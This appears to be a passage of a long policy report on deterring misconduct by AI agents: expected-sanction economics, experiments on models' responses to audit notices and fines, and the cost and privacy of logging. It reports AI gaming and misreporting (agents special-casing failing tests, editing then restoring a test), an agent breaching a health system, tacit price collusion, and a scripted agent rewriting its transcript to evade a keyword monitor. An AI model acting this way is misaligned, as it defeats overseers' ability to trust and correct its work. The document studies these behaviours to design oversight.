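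Prosecuting a leading American company could have worsened Australia's relations with Washington, which was already angry that Australia had banned children under 16 from social media and made platforms pay for posting news. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes the breach as a further strain. Australia also wants AI companies to train models there. The police cited neither consideration, and Australia has been willing to annoy the same companies, for example by refusing them exemptions from copyright law.

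**Encouraging disclosure.** OpenAI reported the breach when it could have kept quiet, and it has notified dozens of other organisations about its models' behaviour. If the first government to receive such a report by email had responded with criminal charges, other companies might have decided not to report.

A government can also impose costs on a company without going to court. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with proposed data centres that were awaiting official approval. According to TimesLIVE, the breach may lead planning authorities to ask harder questions about whether the companies benefit the community. A delayed data centre could cost more than a fine. A principal who estimated the expected sanction from court records alone would miss this cost, though a company that needs nothing from the government wouldn't face it.

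### Inquiries and lawsuits after other incidents

The attack on Hugging Face has drawn a stronger official response, including California's lawsuit and questions from Congress. The US Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating AI companies. Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack, so OpenAI had less control over what became public than it did in Australia.

None of these actions is itself a sanction. An inquiry collects information and may end without a case. A lawsuit can lead to damages or a court order, but the defendant may win or have the order overturned, as Perplexity did against Amazon.

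Someone who estimates the probability of a sanction by counting inquiries, hearings and lawsuits will set it too high. If an authority opens 40 inquiries, brings ten cases and wins four, the chance of a penalty after an inquiry is 10%. Proceedings that end without a penalty still cost a company money through legal fees and bad publicity.

### What Australia proposes

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review that its agencies carried out after the breach. It has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. In a joint statement quoted by iTnews, ministers propose mandatory safety duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia.

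The companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, let outsiders evaluate their models and disclose incidents quickly. They would also have to publish safety frameworks and respond to changes in standards, according to the Guardian's account, relayed by UA.News. A new AI safety regulator could impose "significant penalties" for breaches.

These are plans, some firmer than others. The government expected to give details of the national standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce a bill in 2027. On criminal law, it accepted only a recommendation that agencies "consider options", one of which is to punish "egregious" failures to comply with the new duties.

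Another is a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

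The offence as described covers developers, which for copy 118's login to Supplier A's server would mean the AI laboratory. The retailer and the software firm might both fall outside it, depending on whether a court treated building an agent as developing a model.

The notification duty may be the easiest part to enforce because it does not depend on intent. A regulator would mainly need to know when the company discovered the breach and when it reported it. In the Medicare case those dates were about 11 August and 10 September, and OpenAI has disclosed both.

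### Deadlines and leniency

Australian law already requires companies to disclose intrusions within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE, and the new rules may set a similar duty for AI companies whose products cause intrusions. With a 72-hour limit starting at discovery, OpenAI's email would have arrived about 27 days earlier. The government would still have learned of the breach 57 days after it happened, because OpenAI took 54 days to find it.

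Such a deadline also gives a company another reason not to look for violations, since a developer that never reviewed its agents' past runs would never miss it. The deadline could instead run from when a careful company would have found the breach. But the regulator would then have to decide how quickly a careful company would search billions of runs, and late notification would no longer be easy to prove.

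The report must also reach someone who can act on it. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on all three. A single official address for urgent reports would have cost little and avoided the 36-hour wait in a public mailbox.

Governments can reward companies that come forward. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a rewrite of other outlets' reporting, says companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. The amount of protection will affect how often companies report and how well the law deters them.

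Let *s* be the full fine, *q* the chance that the authority would discover and punish a violation that nobody reported, and *r* the reduced fine for a company that reports itself. A company that weighs only penalties will report if

*r* < *q* × *s*

If the full fine is $50,000 and *q* is 20%, staying silent costs the company $10,000 on average. A reduced fine of $9,000 would lead the company to report, which would save the authority the work of finding the violation. Deterrence would hardly change, because a company planning the violation would expect to lose $9,000 instead of $10,000.

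If *q* is only 2%, the reduced fine has to be below $1,000. The authority would learn of more violations, but a company that gained $10,000 from a violation would still profit after reporting itself and paying the fine. Leniency can improve detection without improving deterrence, because the largest fine an authority can charge a company that reports itself depends on how likely the authority was to catch it without the report.

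A separate penalty for concealment raises that limit. If hiding the violation added $950,000 to the fine, bringing it to $1 million, silence would cost $20,000 on average even with *q* at 2%. The authority could then charge $15,000 for a reported violation, which is less than the average cost of silence but more than the $10,000 gain. This works only if the company could pay $1 million and a court would impose it.

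Leniency does less damage to deterrence when the company didn't choose the violation. OpenAI gained nothing obvious from a list of internal Medicare files, and it had planned no crime that a larger fine could have discouraged, although a fine might have encouraged better containment. Leniency does more damage when a principal orders an illegal act, keeps the profit and then reports it. An authority could reserve the largest penalty reductions for companies whose logs show no such order and require everyone else to give up the gain. It would also need to announce the terms in advance, since a company deciding whether to report can't rely on mercy that officials might not show.

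### When detected cases outnumber prosecutors

Every report creates work for whoever receives it. Services Australia took five days to confirm the single flaw reported in OpenAI's email, and it needed its penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the government would find the capable professionals to carry out its plan.

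The table shows a hypothetical authority that can bring at most 20 prosecutions a year and wins them all. Better logs and identifiers increase the number of cases it detects tenfold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Detected cases | 200 | 2,000 |
| Prosecutions | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of a sanction per detected case | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of a sanction per violation | 0.2% | 0.2% |
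| Expected sanction, with a $50,000 fine | $100 | $100 |

The chance of a sanction per detected case falls to a tenth, which exactly cancels the improvement in detection. If *V* is the number of violations, *D* the number detected and *K* the number the authority can prosecute, then as long as *D* is at least *K*,

*p* = (*D*/*V*) × (*K*/*D*) = *K*/*V*

The number of detected cases drops out, provided the authority picks its cases at random.

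The authority can do better by choosing which cases to prosecute. Suppose it prosecutes the 20 largest cases it detects, and large violations are no easier to detect than small ones. When it detects 2% of violations, those 20 cases come from roughly the 1,000 largest, each of which has a 2% chance of being punished. When it detects 20%, they come from roughly the 100 largest, each of which has a 20% chance. Better detection deters the 100 largest violations more strongly because punishment is ten times as likely, but the chance of punishment for the next 900 falls from 2% to almost zero. An agent that worked out the threshold could keep each violation just below it, so the authority might reserve a few prosecutions for smaller cases picked at random.

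The formula also implies that each additional violation lowers the chance that any other is punished. With the gain and fine from the opening customs example, a violation is profitable while the chance of a sanction is below 20%. If there are 20 prosecutions a year, the chance falls below 20% once there are more than 100 violations. It is only 0.2% with 10,000 violations, but 25% with 80, which makes violating unprofitable. Either widespread violation or widespread compliance could therefore persist with the same staff.

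The authority could get from one to the other by concentrating on a small group. If importers at one port commit 60 of the violations, spending all 20 prosecutions there raises the chance of a sanction to one in three. Once those importers comply, keeping them compliant takes few prosecutions, and the authority can move most of its staff to the next port. Good detection still matters here, even though it dropped out of the formula, because the authority must notice quickly if violations resume at the first port. The importers must also believe that the authority would return.

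The authority can also raise *K* by using penalties that cost less to impose. If a prosecution costs $100,000, the authority's 20 cases use up a budget of $2 million. The same budget would cover penalty notices for all 2,000 detected cases if each notice cost $1,000 to issue. Even a $5,000 fine per notice would raise the expected sanction from $100 to $1,000 per violation. That is still far below a gain of $10,000, but it would stop many violations with smaller gains.

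Notices suit simple breaches such as a missed reporting deadline. They work less well when the facts are disputed, because recipients must be able to appeal. If one recipient in ten appealed and each appeal cost the authority $10,000, appeals would add $2 million and double its spending.

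## How AI agents behave when told about detection and penalties

Penalty notices, deadlines and reduced fines work as calculated only if people or agents respond to them as Becker's formula predicts, and people do so only partly. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed decades of research on deterrence, concludes that a higher chance of being caught deters people more than a harsher punishment does. He stresses that the evidence is more about being caught than about what happens to offenders afterwards. This is encouraging for logs and identifiers, which mainly make violators easier to catch.

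In an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Detection was close to certain, because someone has to wait with the child, yet lateness increased. As Okamoto and colleagues summarise the explanation, parents came to see the fine as a price that gave them permission to be late. Announcing the fine seems to have weakened whatever had kept them punctual before.

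### A purchasing rule with four levels of enforcement

In their purchasing experiment, Okamoto and colleagues looked for the same effect in twelve language models. They combined three wordings of the environmental rule with four levels of enforcement and ran each combination about 25 times per model.

One of the three wordings was a command, stating that the regulation "now requires" certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. A neutral wording said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. The third added that following it was optional. The prompts described the chance of an audit in words, and the researchers assigned rough probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80% for their own analysis. The table shows how often the models chose a certified supplier, with each of the twelve models weighted equally in the averages.

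| | No penalty mentioned | Audit "unlikely but possible", $2,400 fine | Audit "possible", $4,800 fine | Audit "likely", $7,200 fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate expected fine | – | $480 | $2,400 | $5,760 |
| Command: average | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Command: Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 86% | 100% |
| Command: Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral: average | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
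| Neutral: Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 10% | 66% | 86% |
| Neutral: Grok 4.1 Fast | 60% | 8% | 83% | 100% |
| Optional: average | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Optional: Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| Optional: Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 4% | 32% | 68% |

Using an uncertified supplier saved $2,400, so a buyer who cared only about expected cost would break the rule if the fine was small, be roughly indifferent if it was medium, and comply if it was large.

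Google's Gemini 3 Flash came close to this pattern when the rule was a command and the prompt mentioned a fine. Its compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the prompt added an unlikely audit and a small fine, and returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine large. Compliance by Google's Gemma 4 similarly fell from 100% to 48% before recovering. But five of the twelve models, including xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, always obeyed the command at all four levels.

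Grok was much more sensitive under the neutral wording, where the small fine cut its compliance from 60% to 8%. Part of that drop may not be due to the fine, because the neutral prompt without a penalty ended with a remark that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of the regulation, and the versions with a penalty left it out. Gemini's fall is better evidence because the two versions of the command differ only in the sentences about audits and fines.

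The experiment can't show how much of the recovery came from better detection. Between the small and large fines, the audit probability rose from about 20% to about 80% and the fine tripled, so the expected fine rose twelvefold. A model might have responded to the likelier audit, the larger fine or both.

One of the study's other tests came closer to changing detection alone. An employee asking for a supplier added that, according to someone at another company, audits in the area "basically never happen in practice". With the neutral wording and the $2,400 fine, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super complied 50% of the time without this message and 5% with it. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell from 68% to 24%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B stayed above 95%. These drops suggest that some models respond to information about detection. But the message also hinted that the employee wanted the cheaper supplier,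 so a model may have been trying to please. (The paper's main text quotes a different message for this test, about a small pilot, so the figures need some caution.)

### News about another office

Okamoto and colleagues also tested how models responded to news of enforcement elsewhere. In one version, the employee mentioned that the company's Austin office had been fined for a similar purchase. With the neutral wording and an unlikely audit, mentioning the fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%.

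The news changed several things at once. It showed that audits happen, reported a $4,800 fine although the rule in the prompt specified $2,400, and included the legal department's advice to keep the case in mind. If Grok had only replaced $2,400 with $4,800, breaking the rule would still have been cheaper on average unless Grok estimated the chance of a fine at above 50%, and one fine at another office is weak evidence for a probability that high.

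Other versions of the message make fear of a fine look less important. When the employee reported that the Austin office had used a certified supplier and passed an audit, Grok's compliance rose to 60%. Compliance by GLM 4.7 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from 16% to 62% after news of the clean audit, but only to 24% after news of a fine. GLM may have been copying what the other office did.

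Public disapproval had a large effect even without a fine. Adding a note that local community groups had criticised companies for not using certified suppliers raised average compliance to 94%, from 69% for the neutral regulation alone. A complaint that certified suppliers would deliver too late reduced every model's compliance to 9% or below when the wording was neutral and the fine small. If a regulator made audits more likely, an ordinary deadline could still outweigh the effect.

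### Notices to a coding agent

Researchers can test the effect of a notice about recording without mentioning a fine. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks that came with tests. The benchmark's designers had changed the expected answer in one of each task's tests so that no correct program could pass. The agent could still pass by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected. Any pass was therefore a cheat, which avoids arguments over how to classify each case.

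Ghosh added one sentence to the agent's instructions and compared the results on the same 60 impossible tasks. He also ran 30 ordinary tasks to check whether the change made honest work worse.

| Sentence added | Cheats on 60 impossible tasks | Passes on 30 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 29 |
| An AI reviewer will check the full transcript for cheating | 8 | 29 |
| "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards." | 6 | 28 |
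| "This session is recorded." | 6 | 29 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 | 28 |

Every sentence reduced cheating by more than chance would explain. When Ghosh repeated part of the experiment, the agent cheated on 24 tasks without a notice, and on 6 of those when told about the recording. Honest performance barely changed, although 30 tasks are only enough to rule out a large loss.

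The plain instruction worked best even though it mentioned no reviewer or recording, which counts against fear of detection as the main explanation. A notice that someone will review the work may remind the agent that cheating is wrong, or suggest that the user wants a correct program more than a passing test. The instruction also had the advantage of naming the exact behaviour to avoid, which the notices didn't do. Ghosh concludes that the data can't separate the effect of being reminded of the norm from the effect of expecting to be caught.

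A researcher tried to test whether an agent had cheated less only because of the recording. The instructions falsely described a second command tool as private and unrecorded. If the recording were the only reason, the agent might have moved its cheating to that tool. It cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and wrote none of those cheats with the supposedly private tool.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the cheat is in the program the agent submits, where any reader can find it regardless of which tool wrote it. An agent that feared detection would therefore have gained little from using the private tool. A better test would let the agent break a rule without leaving a trace in the finished work, such as by opening a file that the instructions forbid it to open.

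None of the notices mentioned a punishment, so the agent could not work out an expected penalty from them. They do show that changing an agent's instructions can change its behaviour without any improvement in the monitoring itself. Ghosh warns that the effect may not last if models are trained further or learn to discount such notices. If a deployer announced monitoring, never carried it out and kept training its agents on the results, the agents could presumably learn to ignore the announcement.

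The timing of a warning also matters. In 16 of 55 cheats from the first round of experiments, the agent wrote the cheat into its first version of the program, before running any test. A warning that appeared only after several failed attempts would have come too late in those cases.

### Which detector caught the cheats

Ghosh also compared ways of detecting those 55 cheats, using 202 honest passes to measure false alarms. Sonnet committed most of the cheats, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 committed a few.

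| Detector | Cheats caught, of 55 | Honest passes flagged, of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the full record | 55 | 5 |
| Language model reading only the agent's final report | 55 | 5 |
| Fixed rules applied to the record | 27 | 5 |
| Keyword search of the full record | 13 | 10 |

The language model did as well with the final report as with the full record because the agents named the cheat in all 55 cases when asked at the end of the task to explain what they had changed. Without that question, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. A deployer could easily add such a question to every task, but a principal who wants to hide a violation could tell the agent not to answer honestly.

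The language model had some reason to flag the five honest passes. In three, the agent had changed its code to fit a faulty test in an ordinary task. The other two mostly involved attempts to download software from inside a sealed environment.

The fixed rules missed 15 of 41 cheats when agents received no notice and 8 of 9 when a notice told them about an AI reviewer. Ghosh found no sign that the agents were hiding anything. The cheats that followed the notice rarely contained the exact test values that one of the rules checked for. A deployer that announced monitoring and counted only rule-based flags could therefore overestimate how much cheating had fallen.

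The log of each call still recorded changes that did not appear in the final files. In three runs, Sonnet changed the faulty test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored the original in its next step. In a separate demonstration, a scripted agent rewrote its own transcript to hide that it had stolen a password. A simple keyword monitor that read the altered transcript missed the theft, but a signed record that the agent could not reach preserved the evidence. Sonnet did not tamper with its transcript in any of 40 trial runs.

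Ghosh is the study's only author and wrote the logging software it uses. He registered his main hypotheses in advance and reported those that failed, including his expectation that the record would reveal cheats the language model missed. That makes the results more credible, but they come from short programming puzzles and one company's models. He tested most of the notices on Sonnet alone and dropped a planned test with a second model because of its cost. Passing a faulty test also isn't a crime, and an agent might respond differently if an illegal act earned its principal money.

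### Notices and fines in a pricing game

Monitoring notices had much less effect in an experiment where the violation was profitable. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They could not communicate, but each saw the other's past prices. The price would be about $1.47 under full competition and about $1.93 if the two firms acted as one monopoly.

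The researchers measured collusion by profit:

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ)

Here *π* is a firm's average profit, *π*ᴺ its profit under competition and *π*ᴹ its profit under monopoly. A value of 0 means that the firms earn competitive profits, and 1 means that they earn monopoly profits.

| Change to the game | Average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| None; each agent maximises profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
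| Notice that behaviour is monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Notice that thoughts are monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 |
| Notice that both are monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 |
| Instruction to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a warning about penalties | $1.96 | 0.21 |
| Fines imposed by a "warden" model | $1.64 | 0.39 |

The researchers call the effect of the monitoring notices marginal. Each result averages 20 runs that varied widely, and the 95% confidence intervals for 0.44 and 0.28 overlap. The notice about behaviour may have had no effect or may have reduced collusion by a third or more.

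When the agents were told to avoid collusion, prices rose to nearly the monopoly level and customers were worse off. Profits fell, which could make the instruction seem effective, but they fell because the firms set prices badly. Adding a warning that fines could be catastrophic for the business made no clear difference. This may reflect the weakness of a model with only seven billion parameters, since OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4 responded better to the same kind of instruction.

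Plain instructions worked in Ghosh's experiment but failed here. The models' ability is one possible reason. Another is that an agent can easily recognise code written to fool a test, but it is harder to tell which prices amount to collusion when the firms never communicate, and such tacit collusion is largely legal. Telling an agent that it is being watched may help only if the agent knows what the watcher would object to.

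The warden case is the only one in these studies where a pricing agent lost money to fines. The warden, another copy of the same model, set the fines, generally at a few percent of profit. Collusion fell only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.39.

Those fines were probably too small to deter anyone who weighed them against the gain. Each firm earned an average of 27.4 per round without the warden and would have earned 22.3 under competition. Collusion was therefore worth about 5.1, or nearly a fifth of its profit. A firm that paid a fine of 3% would still have come out well ahead. The result fits an agent that compares the fine with the gain, but it fits one that ignores fines equally well. A warden that charged 30% could have told them apart. (Syrnikov and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found larger improvements in a related game where firms choose how much to produce.)

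### Models playing people

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to offer much clearer evidence of deterrence. The researchers gave language models profiles of 10,000 imaginary people, listing details such as age, income, religion and drug use, and asked what each person would do in a tempting situation. The choices included shoplifting from a luxury store and hitting someone with a bottle in a bar.

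Simulated crime rose sharply when, according to the profile, people rarely get in trouble for the act. It fell as the expected consequences became more serious, and disappeared once serious consequences were likely. Like the purchasing experiment, the scale of consequences mixes detection with severity, because it runs from people rarely being punished at the lowest levels to years in prison at the highest.

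The larger difficulty is that the models were predicting what people would do. A model could predict that a desperate man will steal when nobody is watching and still refuse to help with a theft. It may also have learned from its training data that punishment is supposed to deter crime and applied that theory too rigidly, since real crime can persist where punishment is severe.

The researchers support their method by comparing simulated and real crime rates. When given no information about punishment, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B produced a theft rate of 1.16% for one developed country, where the recorded rate was 1.35%. But the recorded rate measures offences per person, while the simulated rate measures choices in a single situation, so the closeness may be a coincidence. Meta's LLaMA3.3-70B matched the same country's theft rate fairly well but overestimated its assault rate by a factor of about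 46.

A smaller simulation by Wang and colleagues more closely resembles the situation of an AI agent working for a company. One model played a profit-maximising firm, and three others played its workers. When new laws closed one loophole, the firm found another way to exploit the workers, such as cutting safety spending instead of wages. In a corrupt version, any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed. In this version, the firm exploited the workers more aggressively, and they filed about half as many lawsuits. The firm's behaviour resembles reasoning about expected sanctions, but the researchers ran each version only six times and had the model play a profit-seeking employer.

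### Calculation or a response to wording

In the purchasing experiment, the models' choices changed with the wording of the regulation even when the gain, the probability of punishment and the fine stayed the same. With an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, Grok always complied when the regulation said it "requires" certified suppliers, 92% of the time when it said "expects", 24% when it said "recommends" and 4% when it said "encourages". An agent that relied purely on expected-sanction reasoning would have made the same choice each time.

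A large fine didn't reliably produce compliance either. When an audit was likely, the fine was $7,200 and the prompt called the rule optional, Gemini still broke the rule 82% of the time. With a fine that size, breaking the rule loses money on average if the chance of being fined is above one in three.

Gemini's fall from 100% to 34% is harder to interpret. Okamoto and colleagues see it as the day-care effect, in which naming a fine turns an obligation into a cost. The model could also have been weighing the risk all along, starting from a higher estimate. A prompt that says only that the law requires certified suppliers might lead it to predict a large fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity. Adding that an audit is unlikely and the fine is $2,400 would then lower its estimate of the risk. Researchers could check this by asking the model to estimate the penalty before telling it the true one.

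Results for different wordings give only mixed support to the idea that Gemini treats the penalty as a price. At the medium level, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the prompt called the payment a "fine" and 28% when it called it a "charge", as one would expect if "charge" sounded like a price. But compliance was 60% with "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial, and 48% with "penalty". Each figure comes from about 25 replies, so chance could explain some of these differences.

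In the most direct test, the company's board gave the agent a policy that amounted to expected-sanction reasoning. The agent was to count fines as part of the total cost and not let them override savings when the expected fine was below the extra cost of a certified supplier. An agent that followed this policy literally would choose the uncertified supplier when the fine was small and the certified one when it was large.

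| Model, with the neutral wording and the board's policy | Compliance at the small fine | Compliance at the large fine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0% | 76% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 48% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |

GPT-OSS and Qwen came closest to weighing the expected fine against the saving. Without the board's policy, they had been among the models most likely to obey the regulation regardless of the fine. Gemini and Grok chose the cheap supplier even when the expected fine was more than twice the saving. They seem to have taken the policy as an order to cut costs and ignored its condition. Better detection wouldn't have changed their choice, because an audit was already likely enough to make the expected fine exceed the saving.

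In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the rule or its enforcement in its explanation before recommending an uncertified supplier. In some replies, the model said the company would still save money after paying the fine. But the researchers grouped these with replies in which the model overrode the rule for any other reason, so it is unknown how many replies compared the fine with the saving.

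Even a complete count might mislead. In the pricing game, the researchers moved the DeepSeek model from almost competitive pricing to strong collusion by altering its internal activity. The model's written reasoning didn't reveal what had changed its behaviour. Another language model read that reasoning and put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout.

A cleaner experiment would state the probability as a number and vary it separately from the fine. With the same $2,400 saving, four combinations would be enough to begin:

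| Chance of being fined | Expected fine of $1,200 | Expected fine of $3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6,000 fine | $18,000 fine |
| 80% | $1,500 fine | $4,500 fine |

A risk-neutral agent would break the rule in the first column and obey it in the second, whatever the chance of being fined. An agent that resembled the people in Nagin's research would comply more often in the 80% row, and a risk-averse one in the 20% row. Repeating all four combinations with "requires" and "recommends" would show how much the wording affects compliance. If the agent's choices changed with the verb but not between rows, raising the probability of detection would do little to deter the agent, although it could still deter the agent's principal.

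## What near-complete detection costs

Even if better detection deters agents and their principals, its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. Software has lowered the expense that Becker objected to, but people still have to check what the software flags, and anyone whose messages are logged loses some privacy.

### What a deployer pays

This estimate is for a company whose agents take a million actions a day. Zhang and colleagues reported how many tokens their monitor used but gave no prices, so the estimate assumes $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 per million for cached input (input the model has recently read), and $15 per million for output. AI companies have charged about this much for mid-sized models, though prices change often.

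When the audit model checked every action, it made 8.15 checks per run, so a million actions would be about 122,700 runs. Each run used 24,800 tokens of new input, 21,100 of cached input and 1,870 of output, which comes to

24,800 × $0.000003 + 21,100 × $0.0000003 + 1,870 × $0.000015 ≈ $0.109

The table also assumes that nearly all runs are lawful and that a reviewer who costs $50 an hour spends 15 minutes on each flag.

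| | Every action audited | Tuned gate | Every action audited in a random 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost per day | $13,300 | $4,400 | $670 |
| Lawful runs flagged per day | 14,500 | 7,200 | 720 |
| Staff cost per day | $181,000 | $90,500 | $9,000 |
| Share of violations flagged | 81.5% | 72.8% | 4.1% |

Staff cost far more than computing in every column. Auditing every action would take about 450 full-time reviewers. Without them, a company would have to leave most flags unread or find a more accurate monitor. If only one lawful run in 1,000 triggered a flag, staff would cost about $1,500 a day and computing would become the larger expense.

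The last few violations are the most expensive to catch. If one run in 10,000 contains a violation, the company's agents commit about 12 a day. Auditing every action instead of using the gate would flag roughly one more of them and cost about $99,000 more. With the more accurate monitor, the extra cost would be about $9,000, close to the $10,000 gain from the false customs declaration. The $99,000 figure is uncertain because it depends on a difference of four false alarms in the test, where the full audit wrongly flagged eight of 68 safe runs and the gate wrongly flagged four. A regulator might still want the full audit if the harm from violations far exceeded the gain.

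Token counts alone can mislead a company choosing between monitors. Before tuning, the gate used 29% fewer tokens than the full audit but would have cost only 9% less at these prices, because it used far less of the cheaper cached text and slightly more new input.

Storage is cheap by comparison. If each action produces 20 kilobytes of text, six months of logs take up about 3.7 terabytes, which would cost about $73 a month at $0.02 per gigabyte. Saving a 500-kilobyte screenshot with each action would raise the bill to about $1,900. (The Consolidated Audit Trail costs far more, but it takes in trillions of records and has to link them.)

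Delay matters more for some tasks than others. If each check took three seconds and the agent had to wait for it, auditing every action would add about 24 seconds to a run and the tuned gate about seven. A buyer ordering packaging wouldn't notice, but a trading agent that competes on speed couldn't wait for the checks, so the company would have to audit its log afterwards.

### Whose information is in the log

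When an agent reads a buyer's mailbox, its log may include messages from people who never agreed to deal with it. The log may also contain passwords, medical details and the agent's written reasoning about them. One break-in could therefore give a thief information that would otherwise be spread over dozens of accounts. If the company sends the log to another firm's model for auditing, that firm receives the information too.

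Flanagan points out that an agent's interactions can reveal what a person was trying to achieve, under what constraints, and which decisions they were willing to hand over. A list of the websites someone visited shows much less. Some people may also use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. A site that requires agents to identify themselves could then get a clue that these visitors have a disability.

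Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use this information for unjustified surveillance. Agents may be easier to watch than people because much of their activity passes through one deployer. An employer could use logs kept for security to see how often employees ask an agent for help, or what they ask about their manager.

### Laws that require logs and laws that limit them

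The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data secure, which usually means monitoring the systems that hold it. It also requires them to collect no more data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is subject to data-protection law, so a deployer can't cite the Act to justify keeping everything. It would usually have to document that it has a legitimate interest in the logs, that the logs are necessary for that interest, and that the privacy of the people in them doesn't outweigh the interest.

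The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues in comments to NIST that this kind of uncertainty leads firms to monitor too little. It calls the problem the "Telemetry Paradox", after telemetry, the data that software records about its own operation. In one example, a hospital uses an agent to process insurance claims. The hospital needs records of the agent's actions and reasoning to detect billing anomalies and hidden instructions from attackers, but those records can contain patients' health information, which American law protects.

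American communications law adds to the uncertainty because it treats intercepting messages in transit differently from accessing stored messages. An agent's software continually copies and forwards text, so it isn't clear which rules apply. Regulators have also penalised both inadequate safeguards and excessive monitoring or data retention. The Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and ordered the alcohol-delivery company Drizly to delete data it no longer needed. France's data-protection authority fined Amazon's warehouse business €32 million for excessive monitoring of employees, and a court reduced the fine to €15 million in December 2025.

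Suppose monitoring would cost a firm $30,000 a year and prevent $40,000 in losses. Its lawyer sees a 10% chance that a regulator will consider the logs excessive and fine the firm $200,000. That raises the expected cost to $50,000, so the firm doesn't monitor. Suppose instead that a clear rule allowed the logs if the firm removed private messages, which would cost $5,000. Monitoring would then cost $35,000 and be worthwhile, and the rule would also protect the people who wrote the messages.

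ICLE accepts that some limits protect people, such as restrictions on reusing security logs to judge employees' performance. It asks NIST to define which records security requires, and it favours technical standards over detailed mandates. According to its *About Us* page, ICLE is privately funded, promotes law and economics in public policy, and has "industry partners" among its supporters. Those partners may gain from lighter rules, which is a reason to check ICLE's evidence but not to dismiss its argument.

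The evidence that unclear law reduces monitoring is mostly indirect. ICLE cites studies in which uncertainty delayed other kinds of investment, but no measurement of how much monitoring agent deployers have given up because of it. It also reports that logging and monitoring were among the most frequent failures in 27 Singapore enforcement cases, even though organisations there had often adopted formal security standards, which suggests that cost or lack of skill matters too. Clearer privacy law also wouldn't change the behaviour of a firm that avoids logs because they could be used against it.

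### What encryption and early deletion can do

Encryption makes a stolen log unreadable without the key. The deployer's administrators can still read the log if they hold the key, and the monitor has to read the unencrypted text to flag anything. A deployer could give the key for older entries to an outside body, which would stop an employer from browsing the archive, but the employer could still read new entries before they were archived.

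Passwords are relatively easy to keep out of a log, because the software around the agent can replace them before writing an entry. An investigator might then be unable to tell that copy 118 used Supplier A's password, unless the software also stored a keyed hash of the password for comparison. Private facts in ordinary sentences are harder to remove. Even without names, a log could identify someone who asked an agent for a wheelchair-accessible flight to a particular job interview.

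With selective disclosure, a regulator sees only part of the log. Merkle proofs let it check a payment it already suspects without seeing the other entries, but a regulator looking for unknown violations doesn't know which entry to ask for. Chan and colleagues suggest matching access to need, so a researcher might receive only totals, and an investigator might have to show a compelling need before seeing a named person's records. The same paper mentions differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether a given person's data is included. It can help a regulator estimate how common a violation is without revealing who committed it.

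Early deletion limits what a thief can take. At any moment, a 30-day log holds about a sixth as much as a six-month log. But OpenAI took about 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion, so a 30-day limit would have erased the evidence. Keeping flagged runs for longer would have helped only if a monitor had flagged that run in the first month. A deployer could delete messages and reasoning after 30 days but keep times, tools and recipients for years. An investigator could still find the payment to Supplier B, but not the instruction behind it.

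### Small firms, registries and anonymity

Setting up logs and getting legal advice cost a small firm almost as much as a large one. If together they cost $100,000 a year, a company whose agents take a million actions a day pays about $0.0003 per action, while one whose agents take 1,000 pays about $0.27. Research that ICLE cites found that about a third of apps left Google's app store because of the GDPR. Small deployers could leave the market for similar reasons, or rent agents from a large company that handles compliance for them.

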